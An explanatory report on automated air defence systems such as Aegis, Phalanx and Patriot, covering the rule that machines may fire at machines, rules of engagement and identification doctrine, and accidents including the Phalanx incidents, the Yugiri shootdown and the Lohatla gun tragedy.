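# Automated air defence and the rule that machines may fire at machines

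## How automated air defence works, and the rule that machines may fire at machines

Automated air defence systems detect, track and shoot down incoming missiles, rockets, drones and aircraft, with a computer carrying out most of the steps. Navies mount them on warships, and armies set them up around bases, cities and troops in the field. Many can work as *supervised autonomous systems*, which select targets and fire by themselves while an operator watches and can stop them. Armed forces have used such systems since about 1980.

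The history of automated air defence matters for autonomous weapons in general because engineers, officials and campaigners have since proposed that a weapon should be allowed to select and attack objects on its own, but not people. This report calls that principle the *machine-against-machine rule*. Air defence crews have worked under something close to it for more than forty years, long enough to ask whether the permission stayed limited to missiles or led to people being harmed.

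Four systems recur in that history. Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Its radar can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). By about 2017 the navy had 84 ships equipped with Aegis. Phalanx is a fast-firing 20-millimetre gun with its own radar, a ship's last defence against a missile that has got past its other defences. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) dates its first installation to 1980, aboard the carrier *Coral Sea*. Patriot is the US Army's ground-based missile system against aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. The army first fielded it in January 1984, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an army engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years. Iron Dome, which Israel brought into service in 2011, intercepts short-range rockets and shells, except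 those its computer calculates are heading for empty ground.

Such weapons are common. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites estimates that 89 states operate air defence systems and that more than 45 have close-in guns or missiles on their ships, about 2,000 in all. Manufacturers had built over 850 Phalanx guns by 2017. These figures don't show how crews use the weapons, and a companion catalogue of 28 systems, *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021), cautions that outsiders cannot be sure of the rules crews follow.

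### One object, from detection to abort

Most of these systems have a *semi-automatic mode*, in which they fire only if the operator approves, and an *automatic mode*, in which they fire unless the operator stops them. The names vary, and a navy training text, *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, calls Phalanx's modes "automatic" and "manual". The two modes differ at one step in a longer chain, which soldiers call the detect-to-engage sequence or kill chain. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes how the US military automated that chain piece by piece until some weapons could carry out all of it.

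Suppose an object approaches a defended ship or battery. The radar picks up an echo, and the computer separates it from the clutter of waves and terrain. If further echoes fit the path of one moving body, the computer opens a *track*, a running record of the object's position, speed, height and assigned type. In either mode, operators do little at this stage except watch a symbol appear on a screen.

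The computer then *classifies* the track by comparing its speed, height and path with the patterns for aircraft, cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and other types of object. One of these types, the *anti-radiation missile*, homes in on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself. The computer assigns the type in both modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator who doubts the classification can withhold approval to fire. In automatic mode, the operator has to notice the problem and intervene before the system fires.

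*Identification* is the separate step of deciding whether the object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. One source of evidence is *IFF* (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer. A correct answer is good evidence of a friend. No answer is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friendly jet with a broken transponder stays silent just as an enemy bomber or a missile does, and an airliner does not carry the military codes. The computer also checks the track against engagement zones, which planners draw up from the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft. People do the rest of the identification. In Hawley's account of Patriot, the radar detects and classifies the object, and people then add outside information and context, such as a known flight plan or a warning from headquarters. They do this in both modes,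 but in automatic mode what they know affects the engagement only if they order the system to stop.

The machine-against-machine rule depends mostly on classifying an object as a missile or an aircraft, because that determines whether anyone can be aboard. Identifying the object as friendly or hostile doesn't establish this. A wrong classification can also lead to a wrong identification, since nobody expects a ballistic missile to reply to an IFF signal.

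The computer then ranks the threats, works out where an interceptor could meet each one and assigns a weapon. In semi-automatic mode it waits for an operator's approval before firing. In automatic mode it fires unless the operator vetoes the launch within seconds. After launch, the computer guides the interceptor, or the interceptor's own seeker takes over near the target. A Patriot operator can still abort the missile in flight, but a gun operator can only cut the burst short, because rounds already fired can't be recalled.

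Bode and Watts argue that the modes, though clearly different on paper, differ less in use. When the system works at machine speed, they argue, an operator with a few seconds to approve a shot is in much the same position as one with a few seconds to veto it. Hawley criticises Patriot's automatic mode for being mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence one part of the engagement and leave the rest to the computer.

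### Why the automatic mode exists

The case for automatic fire rests on a short piece of arithmetic. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a missile that skims the sea until it comes over the horizon. For a ship's radar *a* metres above the water and a missile *b* metres above it, the missile comes into view at a distance of about 4.12 × (√*a* + √*b*) kilometres. With the radar at 17 metres and the missile at 3, that is 24 kilometres. A missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers about 0.3 kilometres each second, so the time to impact is

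24 km ÷ 0.3 km/s = 80 seconds.

At three times the speed of sound, roughly 1 kilometre per second, it is 24 seconds.

The crew has less time than this because the interceptor also needs time to reach the missile. If the interceptor also travels at 1 kilometre per second and the operator takes 20 seconds to approve the shot, the supersonic missile is 4 kilometres away at launch. The two meet 2 kilometres from the ship, with no time for a second attempt. Ousborne pointed out in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993) that debris from intercepts at very short range can strike the ship, and that clutter near a coast and the small radar echo of modern missiles can delay detection further. Close-in weapons have even less time. The Dutch-built Goalkeeper gun reaches about 2 kilometres and, according to Watts and Bode's catalogue, needs 5 to 6 seconds to react, while the slower missile crosses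 those 2 kilometres in under 7 seconds.

If four supersonic missiles arrived together, an operator who dealt with them one by one would have about six seconds for each. Planners call an attack a *saturation attack* when more weapons arrive at once than people could handle one by one. Hawley criticises how the army used Patriot's automatic mode, but he accepts that it is necessary against such attacks. He also accepts that it is necessary against ballistic missiles, because those engagements are too complex and too quick for step-by-step human control.

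Holding fire also carries risks. The GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2000), an audit for the US Congress, called extra reaction time the key to defeating future cruise missiles. It also cited the 1987 attack on the frigate USS *Stark*, in which anti-ship missiles killed 37 sailors.

Still, the arithmetic supports automatic fire only in some situations. Eighty seconds against one subsonic missile is enough for a trained operator to look at a screen and press a button. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020) divided the time that a threat allows among the steps of the chain, and its simulated scenarios ranged from human decisions under low stress to full automation only under high stress. But crews must choose the setting before they know which situation they will face. Ousborne recommended that operators manage the system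 through doctrine fixed in advance and not try to react in real time. People then exercise their judgement when they write the doctrine, without knowing what will be in the sky, instead of at the moment of firing. Ousborne also warned that dense commercial air traffic near coasts makes hostile, neutral and friendly tracks hard to tell apart.

Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit and the tolerance for error was very high. Patriot works in the lower atmosphere, among aircraft, where the conditions that justified the mode no longer hold. When the army first fielded Patriot, the guidance for crews was not to use automatic mode at all. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles.

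### Canning's proposal

In 2006 John Canning, a chief engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, offered these systems as a model for all autonomous weapons. His presentation, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, divides the proposal into two halves: "Let the machines target other machines" and "Let men target men". Armed robots would find and destroy weapons by themselves, but a human operator would take control when commanders wanted to attack a person. A "dial-a-level" switch would move the robot between the two modes.

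His most practical reason was cost. Under existing practice, each armed robot needed an operator to keep it from killing someone by accident, and Canning thought this would make large numbers of robots unaffordable. He also hoped machines could disarm an enemy without killing. A robot might warn a fighter that it was about to destroy his weapon, perhaps drive him away from it with non-lethal means, and give him the choice to abandon it and live. He argued that less killing would also make a lasting peace easier to secure.

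Canning proposed a restriction tighter than the law of war as he understood it. He quotes a US Air Force lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, as saying that forces may target both people and objects when they are military objectives, and that between the gunman and his gun "legally there's no difference". Because the rule is stricter than the law, it is easy to accept, but on this reading the law does not require it, and whoever sets the policy can change it.

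He cited weapons already in service as precedents. Aegis had a setting called Auto-Special that allowed "hands-off" engagement, from detecting a target to checking whether it had been destroyed. Phalanx and Patriot also had automatic modes. He also cited a Tomahawk missile that searched for ships and CAPTOR, a mine that released a torpedo at submarines. He wrote that each of these weapons targets "either the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer", and that any deaths would be a secondary consequence.

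The bow and the arrow are different cases, though. An incoming missile is an arrow and has nobody in it. A warship or submarine is a bow with a crew inside, and a torpedo that destroys the submarine will very probably kill them. The US policy term *materiel target* has the same ambiguity. It means an object rather than a person, but the object can be a crewed bomber or a truck with people inside. *Robot Rules of War* (2007), a press account of Canning's idea, gives an extreme example in which the rule limits what the weapon aims at but puts almost no limit on who gets killed. A robot that spots an insurgent holding an AK-47 may destroy the rifle, and if the man dies, his death counts as collateral damage.

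In air defence, the rule that machines may fire at machines has drawn support from people who agree on little else, largely because they are thinking of incoming munitions. Bode and Watts quote the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, as finding Phalanx and Iron Dome acceptable because they work within tight limits, they "target munitions rather than people", and a human can override them. In 2014 a British minister told Parliament that people acquire all targets in UK operations except with a few "defensive anti-materiel systems" such as Phalanx, and that even with those a human must authorise the release of weapons.

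### Three routes to human harm

People can be harmed under the rule through *misidentification*, when the system or its crew mistakes an aircraft with people aboard for a missile. In the stricter terms above, this is usually an error of classification, sometimes compounded by an error of identification. The best-known case is the Patriot shoot-downs of allied jets in 2003. Soldiers call it *fratricide* when the victims belong to the shooter's own or allied forces.

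*Harm to bystanders* can occur even when the system correctly identifies a missile or drone. Whether the system hits the target or narrowly misses, debris, stray rounds or the interceptor can fall on someone. Better classification does not prevent this, but controlling where and in which direction the weapon may fire helps.

In a *widened permission*, commanders or manufacturers extend a system's automatic mode to new kinds of target, each a little more likely than the last to have people in or near it. The navy's current version of Phalanx, first installed in 1999, added small fast boats, helicopters and drones to the original missiles and aircraft. Russia's export agency advertises a comparable naval gun, the AK-630M-2, for use against "open enemy manpower" on shore. Neither example is enough to establish a widened permission, because crews may be allowed to fire at the new targets only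 by hand. Watts and Bode's catalogue describes human-directed fire for the Russian gun's shore targets.

Containment and drift would therefore produce different evidence. Under containment, systems in automatic mode would fire only at the types of object their commanders had approved, inside the approved area and period. The Pentagon's 2023 directive, in a passage annotated by CNAS (2023), sets a similar test, that engagements should stay within the time, place and other limits that commanders and operators intended. Forces would also narrow the permission after an accident, and require human approval whenever they added a target that might carry people. Under drift, automatic mode would change from an emergency setting to a routine one, or new target types would be added in a software upgrade with no decision on record. Repeated accidents of one kind, with the rules unchanged after each,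 would also count as drift, because they would mean that the force had come to accept the deaths.

A single misidentification fits neither description neatly. It shows that the rule failed to protect someone, but the rule may still permit exactly what it did before. The system's mode also matters. If an operator looked at a wrong label and approved the shot, the death is evidence about the label and about human judgement under pressure, and much weaker evidence about letting machines fire by themselves.

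Bode and Watts believe that drift has already happened. They argue that decades of air defence have made a minimal human role in particular targeting decisions seem normal, without public debate. Their evidence concerns how much the operator still does, not what the system shoots at. A system that needs almost nothing from its operator may still fire only at missiles, and a crew in full manual control can shoot down an airliner. The record is also uneven, because shoot-downs lead to inquiries while near misses may be known only from stories. Hawley mentions several "close calls" with friendly aircraft in the 1991 war, all anecdotal.

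## Rules of engagement for defences that can fire by themselves

An air defence crew needs permission to fire, whichever mode its system is in. Commanders give most of that permission in advance through *rules of engagement*, the orders that set out when a force may start or continue fighting. For US forces, the main public text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), though a new edition came out in April 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* notes one change to the definition of combat identification, from "attaining" to "achieving", so the 2017 wording is still a fair guide to that part. The US Army shares a more detailed manual with the other services, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), which has appendices on the military's classified network.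 Outsiders can therefore learn how the permission works in general, but can rarely find out which settings a particular battery had at a given time.

### Weapons free, tight and hold

The order that matters most from hour to hour is the *weapons control status*, which sets how sure a unit must be before it fires. US and NATO forces use the same three levels, with nearly the same tests:

- **Weapons free:** the unit may fire at any track it has not positively identified as friendly.
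- **Weapons tight:** the unit may fire only at tracks it has positively identified as hostile.
- **Weapons hold:** the unit may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

The other rules of engagement still apply under all three weapons control statuses (free, tight and hold), so weapons free does not allow a crew to shoot at an airliner it has recognised. Under weapons free, the crew may fire at a track that nobody can identify, but under weapons tight it may not.

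Commanders can set different statuses for different types of object, for example free for ballistic missiles and tight for aircraft. A standing order of this kind is close to the machine-against-machine rule and has the same main weakness, because the crew will apply the looser test to any aircraft the computer has misclassified as a missile.

### Positive and procedural identification

The tests for weapons free and weapons tight both depend on the words "positively identified". *Positive identification* is identification based on evidence from the object itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept an IFF reply, a visual sighting, the object's point of origin, its electronic emissions, and a secure radio report of position that matches the radar contact. A ballistic missile climbing out of enemy territory is easily identified by its point of origin. An aircraft is harder to identify. Failure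 to answer IFF proves little, so a crew under weapons tight needs some other evidence before it can fire.

*Procedural identification* classifies an object by whether it follows the rules of the airspace. Planners separate aircraft by place, height, heading and time, and they give returning pilots safe corridors. A track that keeps to its corridor at the right height and time counts as friendly, while one that strays may count as hostile unless something else positively identifies it. A jet with a dead transponder can still get home by flying the corridor exactly, but if the pilot swerves out of it to avoid a storm, neither the transponder nor the flight path identifies the jet as friendly.

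NATO's airspace control doctrine has a similar pair of methods. Under positive control, controllers track an aircraft and talk to its pilot, while under procedural control they rely on agreed routes and times. NATO has also made Mode 5, an encrypted form of IFF, the standard for aircraft entering a theatre of operations, and added AWACS radar aircraft to the authorities that may assign an identity.

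The commander decides how much procedural evidence counts. If the rules allow a crew to treat a straying aircraft as hostile, weapons tight protects unidentified aircraft much less than its wording suggests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that when many aircraft and cruise missiles attack at once, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction, it may be necessary to accept weaker identification and more friendly fire so that fewer attackers get through.

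They also describe two shortcuts for identifying aircraft. In formation assessment, a crew applies the identity of one aircraft to others flying with it, a method the manual compares to "guilt by association". In auto-identification, a system such as Aegis or Patriot assigns the identity with "no man in the loop". The Joint Chiefs warn that this can lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians, or protect an enemy by mistake.

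Auto-identification is separate from automatic fire. A crew in semi-automatic mode may approve every shot but rely on identities that the computer assigned. The crew can refuse to fire, but may have little independent evidence on which to base a refusal.

International air corridors stay open to civil aircraft, including those an adversary operates, until the competent authority closes the route and issues a notice to pilots. An airliner from a hostile country can therefore be flying there legitimately. The Joint Chiefs tell commanders to make the airspace plan, the air defence plan and the rules of engagement agree on this point.

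### Who may order the shot

US doctrine separates the authority to identify a track from the authority to fire at it. An intermediate level, *commit authority*, allows a headquarters to send a fighter towards an object or have a battery track and target it, but not to order the attack. Ordering the attack requires *engagement authority*, which the joint force commander holds and normally delegates to an area air defence commander, who may pass it to regional or sector commanders. A commander may delegate commit authority but keep engagement authority, so that a junior headquarters does not widen a conflict by accident. Engagement authority for the long-range interceptors that defend the US homeland comes from the president.

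The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe decentralised control as normal for air and missile defence. Under this arrangement, a higher headquarters monitors the firing units and intervenes only to spread fire across the targets or to stop an attack on friendly aircraft. Under centralised control, the headquarters assigns each target to a firing unit.

If the battery is also in automatic mode, headquarters supervises the crew much as the crew supervises the computer. Neither has to approve individual shots, and both can only veto them. Both may be looking at the same track with the same wrong label, so the second veto adds less safety than it seems to.

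### Aegis doctrine statements

Rules of engagement are instructions to people. On an Aegis ship, officers turn some of them into *doctrine statements*, conditional rules for the ship's central computer, Command and Decision. An invented example is "If a track is not friendly, is approaching from the north, flies below 50 metres and is faster than 250 metres per second, engage it." Each statement also sets how much the computer may do on its own.

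Aegis has four levels of control over its weapons. In manual mode, a person works through the engagement. In Semi-Auto, the computer prepares part of the firing solution. In Auto SM, it prepares more, but despite the name a person must still act before the ship launches a missile. Only Auto-Special, the mode that Canning cited, lets the system fire without human action.

The captain can mix these levels, for instance by choosing Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles. The computer may then fire by itself at missiles, while people decide whether to fire at anything that could have a pilot. This setting applies the rule that machines may fire at machines, but it protects a pilot only if the aircraft does not fly like a missile.

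Work on the statements starts months before a deployment. A board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors considers the likely missions, the intelligence and the region, and the captain approves the result. The crew groups the statements into packages, some for ordinary conditions and some for saturation attacks, and the captain can switch on a package with one button. On arrival, the crew tests the statements against real traffic to see whether any of it would trigger a launch. A key-operated switch cuts power to the weapons during the test. Only the captain, or a watch officer the captain has authorised in writing, may activate the statements.

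Captain Galluch, a former commander of the destroyer USS *Ramage*, was comfortable spending months in the Persian Gulf with no doctrine statements active, provided that tested ones were ready. His crew could launch quickly enough without them. He ran a simulator demonstration in which sailors took under a minute to fire manually and less than half that time in Semi-Auto. In Auto-Special the missile launched within a few seconds, but only after an officer had turned the key, and the officer turned it back immediately after the launch. The crew then showed they could destroy a missile in flight.

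This was a demonstration by trained sailors with an experienced captain in the room. It shows that the procedure allows human control at machine speed, but it is much weaker evidence of how a tired crew would behave in a crowded strait. Galluch himself argued for Auto-Special on the grounds that a watch of ten or twelve people, busy with fighters, patrol boats and a helicopter, can miss a missile.

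An Aegis captain, who is responsible for the ship, can adjust the automation to suit the place and the mission. Patriot crews in 2003 had less room for judgement because they had only a handful of modes, each with rules that dated from years earlier.

The system's settings can also fail to match the current order. If headquarters changes the weapons control status from free to tight, someone aboard has to make sure that every active statement meets the stricter test. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets its guidelines partly by defining levels of autonomy. An Aegis ship can move from one level to another when the captain activates a different statement, without any change to the hardware.

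### One track under each status, and the self-defence exception

Suppose a battery is guarding an airfield. A track appears 60 kilometres away, heading for the airfield at 0.25 kilometres per second, and will arrive in four minutes. It does not answer IFF, it is outside every corridor, and no flight plan matches it.

At 20 kilometres, an object that the computer has classified as an aircraft dives towards the battery and speeds up to 0.5 kilometres per second, a speed that both fighters and missiles can reach. The computer reclassifies it as an anti-radiation missile.

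| Weapons control status | While the track is unidentified | When it appears to attack the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Free | The crew may fire | The crew may fire |
| Tight | The crew may not fire without a hostile identification | The crew may fire in self-defence |
| Hold | The crew may not fire without a formal order | The crew may fire in self-defence |

In the first stage, the weapons control status makes a large difference. Under weapons tight or hold, the crew can use the four minutes to call headquarters, ask a neighbouring radar crew or wait for a fighter to take a look. Under weapons hold, the crew needs an order to fire even after a firm hostile identification.

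The difference disappears in the second stage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the right of self-defence is inherent in all rules of engagement and weapons control procedures. A unit commander is also obliged to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. No headquarters can suspend this right or obligation by ordering weapons hold.

The limits of the self-defence exception are less clear when the track dives at the airfield rather than the battery. The Joint Chiefs extend the right of self-defence to other US forces nearby and to anyone else named in the mission's rules. The U.S. Air Force cautions that self-defence "may or may not extend to defense of others" and leaves the answer to the special instructions for each operation. Two batteries under weapons hold could therefore have different permissions to fire at the same track, depending on whether their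 instructions cover the defence of their neighbours.

The crew also has much less time. Suppose that its interceptor averages 1 kilometre per second and that it wants to hit the object at least 4 kilometres away. While the interceptor covers those 4 kilometres in four seconds, the object covers another 2, so the crew must launch before the object is 6 kilometres away:

(20 km − 6 km) ÷ 0.5 km/s = 28 seconds.

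In those 28 seconds, almost every earlier check no longer applies. The crew does not need an order or have to establish whose aircraft this is, because the apparent attack replaces a hostile identification. The Joint Chiefs do ask forces to de-escalate if time and circumstances permit, but once the aircraft is reclassified as a missile, the crew has a reason to skip that step too, because there is no pilot to warn by radio.

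Most of the evidence that an aircraft or missile is attacking comes from its path and the label the computer assigns based on that path. A friendly jet returning to base may descend towards the place the battery defends, and if the computer labels it a missile, the operator has only seconds to find contrary evidence. In 2003, a Patriot crew fired in self-defence and shot down a British Tornado after its system classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile.

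Weapons free is looser on paper than the self-defence exception, since it allows a crew to fire at an unknown track that is not attacking anyone. But a commander chooses weapons free for a particular period and area, and can avoid it when friendly aircraft are about. The self-defence exception applies all the time, even when headquarters has ordered weapons hold because every aircraft in the sky is friendly.

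Removing the exception would be worse for the crews. A battery that had to wait for headquarters could be destroyed before the answer came, and a ship's last-ditch gun would be almost useless. Commanders can move the checks earlier, as Aegis captains do when they test their statements against local traffic, and can require more than one kind of evidence before the computer assigns the missile label. Either measure has to be in place before the 28 seconds begin.

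### The 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine

On 25 June 2026 Bloomberg reported, based on internal documents, that the Pentagon had revised its joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how US forces choose and attack targets. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises the story. The Pentagon approved the new text in April 2026 but has not published it. Under the existing procedure a human operator starts each action, but the revision anticipates systems in which AI could start some steps while a person supervises.

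In *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on a software company's blog, Wondrasek (2026) quotes the new text's description of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and its warning against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. He reads the change as ending the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger, which goes further than the Pentagon's account. According to Amoussou, a defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military commanders keep control of each engagement. Starting a step in the targeting process may only mean proposing a target for someone else to examine.

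Neither account mentions air defence, and nothing suggests that the revision changes when a battery or ship may fire at an incoming object. Air defence has its own joint manual, with the rules described above. Its crews have worked for decades with machines that begin an engagement while people watch, so the arrangement would not be new to them.

The two bodies of doctrine overlap on attacks against enemy launchers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider attacking missiles and aircraft before launch and shooting them down afterwards to be parts of the same mission, and they treat mobile ballistic missile launchers as targets that forces must find and strike quickly. If the revision affects missile defence, it will most likely do so here. Unlike an incoming missile, a launcher usually has a crew, so using AI to start the search for one is a step towards attacking people.

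The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) announced that the service's own targeting manual incorporates updates from the joint one.

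## Automatic guns: the Phalanx accidents and the Lohatla shooting

Close-in guns leave people less to do than any other air defence. A Patriot crew under weapons tight may have minutes to work out whose aircraft it is tracking, but a ship's crew that has switched Phalanx to automatic mode has already given it permission to fire, and the gun opens fire about ten seconds before a missile would hit. If letting machines fire at machines tends to get people hurt, the accident record of these guns should reflect that.

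### How Phalanx picks a target

Watts and Bode describe the automatic sequence for one missile. The search radar picks it up at 10 miles, and the software opens a track and assigns the missile a priority. At 5 miles a second radar, which controls the gun, locks on. At about 2 miles the gun starts firing and continues until it has destroyed or diverted the missile. Then it turns to the next threat or ceases fire. A missile flying at 0.3 kilometres per second is 53 seconds from the ship at 10 miles, 27 seconds at 5 miles and 11 seconds at 2 miles. An operator therefore has about 42 seconds to stop the gun from firing at all, and less if he is slow to notice the track.

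The software uses radar measurements to check whether an object is getting closer, whether its course could bring it into the ship, and whether its speed falls between a lower and an upper limit. It does not compare the track with a stored picture of a missile. A seabird is too slow to pass, and an airliner crossing well off to one side is on the wrong heading. A fighter coming straight at the ship passes every test, as intended, because the navy also wanted the gun to defend against attacking aircraft.

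None of the tests establishes whose aircraft it is, and Phalanx sends no IFF query of its own. *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, a navy fact sheet on the Pentagon's Gulf War website, GulfLINK, lists nine automatic functions, from search and threat evaluation to kill assessment and cease fire, but identification is not one of them. Other equipment on the ship can send the coded query, and the crew can hold the gun back if a friendly reply comes in, but only if someone is paying attention.

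Phalanx is an odd model for the machine-against-machine rule, because the gun has no way to distinguish objects with people aboard from objects without. Whether it shoots at people depends on when the captain switches on automatic mode and who happens to be flying nearby at the time.

The gun corrects its aim while it fires. Its radar tracks both the target and the outgoing shells, and its computer measures how far the shells miss by and adjusts the barrels. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting. It makes the gun accurate within a burst, but it relies on observing misses, and the early versions fired 50 rounds a second. The naval rounds are solid metal, with no explosive to break them up in the air, so those that miss keep going until they hit something or fall into the sea.

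### Rounds that miss

On 11 October 1989 the amphibious cargo ship USS *El Paso* was exercising with the assault ship USS *Iwo Jima* about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. Projectiles or shrapnel from *El Paso*'s Phalanx killed *Iwo Jima*'s navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, 32, and injured another sailor aboard.

That week, the navy called it a routine gunnery exercise and did not describe the target or the gun's mode. In the version usually told since, the gun hit a target drone, then fired again as the drone fell towards the sea, with *Iwo Jima* in the line of fire. This fits how the gun works, since a falling drone can still be approaching the ship at speed. But this version is second-hand and does not specify the gun's mode. If it is right, the gun had the correct target throughout, so better classification would not have saved Kirtley, but a block on firing towards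 *Iwo Jima* would have.

The evidence of automatic mode is firmer for the frigate USS *Jarrett*, whose Phalanx hit the battleship USS *Missouri* on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. *Missouri* was shelling an Iraqi-held island, with *Jarrett* two to three miles off its port side. The battleship released chaff, clouds of reflective strips that draw radar-guided missiles away from a ship. *Jarrett*'s Phalanx fired a quick burst at the chaff.

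The Pentagon's account, GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, takes its description of the damage from *Missouri*'s former executive officer. He estimated that four rounds struck the ship. Most had so little energy left that they bounced off, leaving dents, but one pierced thin plating and passed through a guest berth. Nobody was hurt. *Missouri* was at or beyond about the distance at which Phalanx is supposed to shoot at missiles, so friendly ships can be hit even outside the gun's useful range.

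The cause is less clear. The Pentagon's investigators, who were tracing who might have come into contact with depleted uranium ammunition, said only that the gun malfunctioned "for some reason". They placed the burst during an attack by an Iraqi Silkworm missile, which the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot down. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* instead places it later that afternoon, after *Gloucester* had left. In this version, Iraqi troops had dynamited an oil well, and another British destroyer, HMS *Exeter*, saw the smoke and mistakenly warned of a missile. *Missouri* then released its chaff.

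The later account is more specific about which ships were present. It also changes the lesson, because in it a false alarm by people led to the launch of the chaff that set off the gun. Neither account explains why the gun's tests did not reject the chaff. Chaff slows to roughly wind speed soon after launch, so it should have failed the speed test.

Stray rounds are a much bigger problem on land, where they may fall on a town. The land-based version of Phalanx, called Centurion, shoots at rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. As early as 2005, the US military sent it to Iraq, where it defended places such as Baghdad's Green Zone, the fortified government district. Military Wiki's *Phalanx CIWS* also records its use during the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan.

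Centurion fires explosive rounds instead of the navy's solid ones. Each round carries a tracer, a small charge that burns in flight, and explodes when the tracer burns out if it hasn't hit anything. People below then face small fragments instead of whole shells. Crews can also set directions in which the gun may not fire. Watts and Bode quote the manufacturer, Raytheon, as saying that the control stations help operators on land identify and confirm incoming threats.

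Self-destruction has to work nearly every time to be much use, because the gun fires so many rounds. At 75 rounds a second, a four-second burst is 300 rounds. If one round in a hundred failed to explode in the air (an invented figure), three live shells would come down under the line of fire after every such burst. Fragments of the intercepted mortar bomb come down too. A base under attack may still be better off, since the bomb would otherwise have exploded among the people it was aimed at, but the neighbours benefit less because they weren't the target.

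### The *Yugiri* and the towed target

The Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American aircraft on 4 June 1996, during a naval exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The aircraft, a two-seat A-6E Intruder attack jet, was towing a target for the destroyer's Phalanx guns. The target was about six feet long and made of material that reflected radar well. Phalanx locked onto the jet instead, and its rounds set the engines on fire. The pilot and the bombardier-navigator ejected, and a boat from *Yugiri* picked them up within minutes. The pilot needed surgery for cuts to his face, and the bombardier-navigator had only scrapes.

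According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the first explanation was a mechanical failure in the gun, but investigators then attributed the shootdown to human error. The review board, which Watts and Bode quote, found that Phalanx was in manual control and that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before the jet had left the area the gun could engage.

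How serious this error was depends on the length of the tow cable. US officials said the target was 2.5 miles (about 4 km) behind the jet, while a Japanese defence official said 100 metres. At the jet's speed of 340 knots, or about 175 metres per second, the target would have followed about 23 seconds behind by the American figure and just over half a second behind by the Japanese one. The officer only had to wait if the gap was 23 seconds, but nobody could have timed the order safely within half a second, and the fault would then lie with whoever planned the exercise. The American figure is easier to believe, if only because few pilots would agree to tow a live-fire target 100 metres behind them.

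*Yugiri* is the clearest case here of a gun directed at a crewed aircraft instead of an uncrewed object, and a person gave the order. Phalanx might well have fired at the jet in automatic mode too. The jet and the target it was towing had nearly the same speed and heading, so Phalanx's tests could not reliably distinguish them, and the jet came into range first. The navy added cameras aligned with the gun to later versions, partly so that it could fire at boats. The War Zone describes the cameras as a useful visual check for friendly aircraft, though they help only if somebody looks at the picture before the gun fires.

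### Lohatla

The deadliest of the four accidents involved a different gun, the Swiss-designed Oerlikon 35-millimetre, which has two barrels and can aim under computer control. On 12 October 2007 South African soldiers were firing eight of these guns at the army's Lohatla training centre, in the Northern Cape. One gun swung round and fired along the line of the others, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

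The defence minister, Lekota (2007), described the exercise in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. The guns stood 20 metres apart, facing the same way, and the crews were using live ammunition for the first time. They were shooting at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. All eight guns were in manual mode, in which the crew sights the gun on the target and then clamps the barrel in place. In electric mode, the barrels move freely and a computer keeps them inside preset boundaries. The gun at the far right of the line stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung completely to the left and one barrel fired.

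Reports of the burst differ widely. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, reported that the gun fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer tried to stop it. Lekota said it fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second. In the version of his statement in Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), the burst lasted an eighth of a second. This gun cannot fire that fast. Each barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, or nine a second, so 15 to 20 rounds would take roughly two seconds, which is still too short for anyone to run over and intervene.

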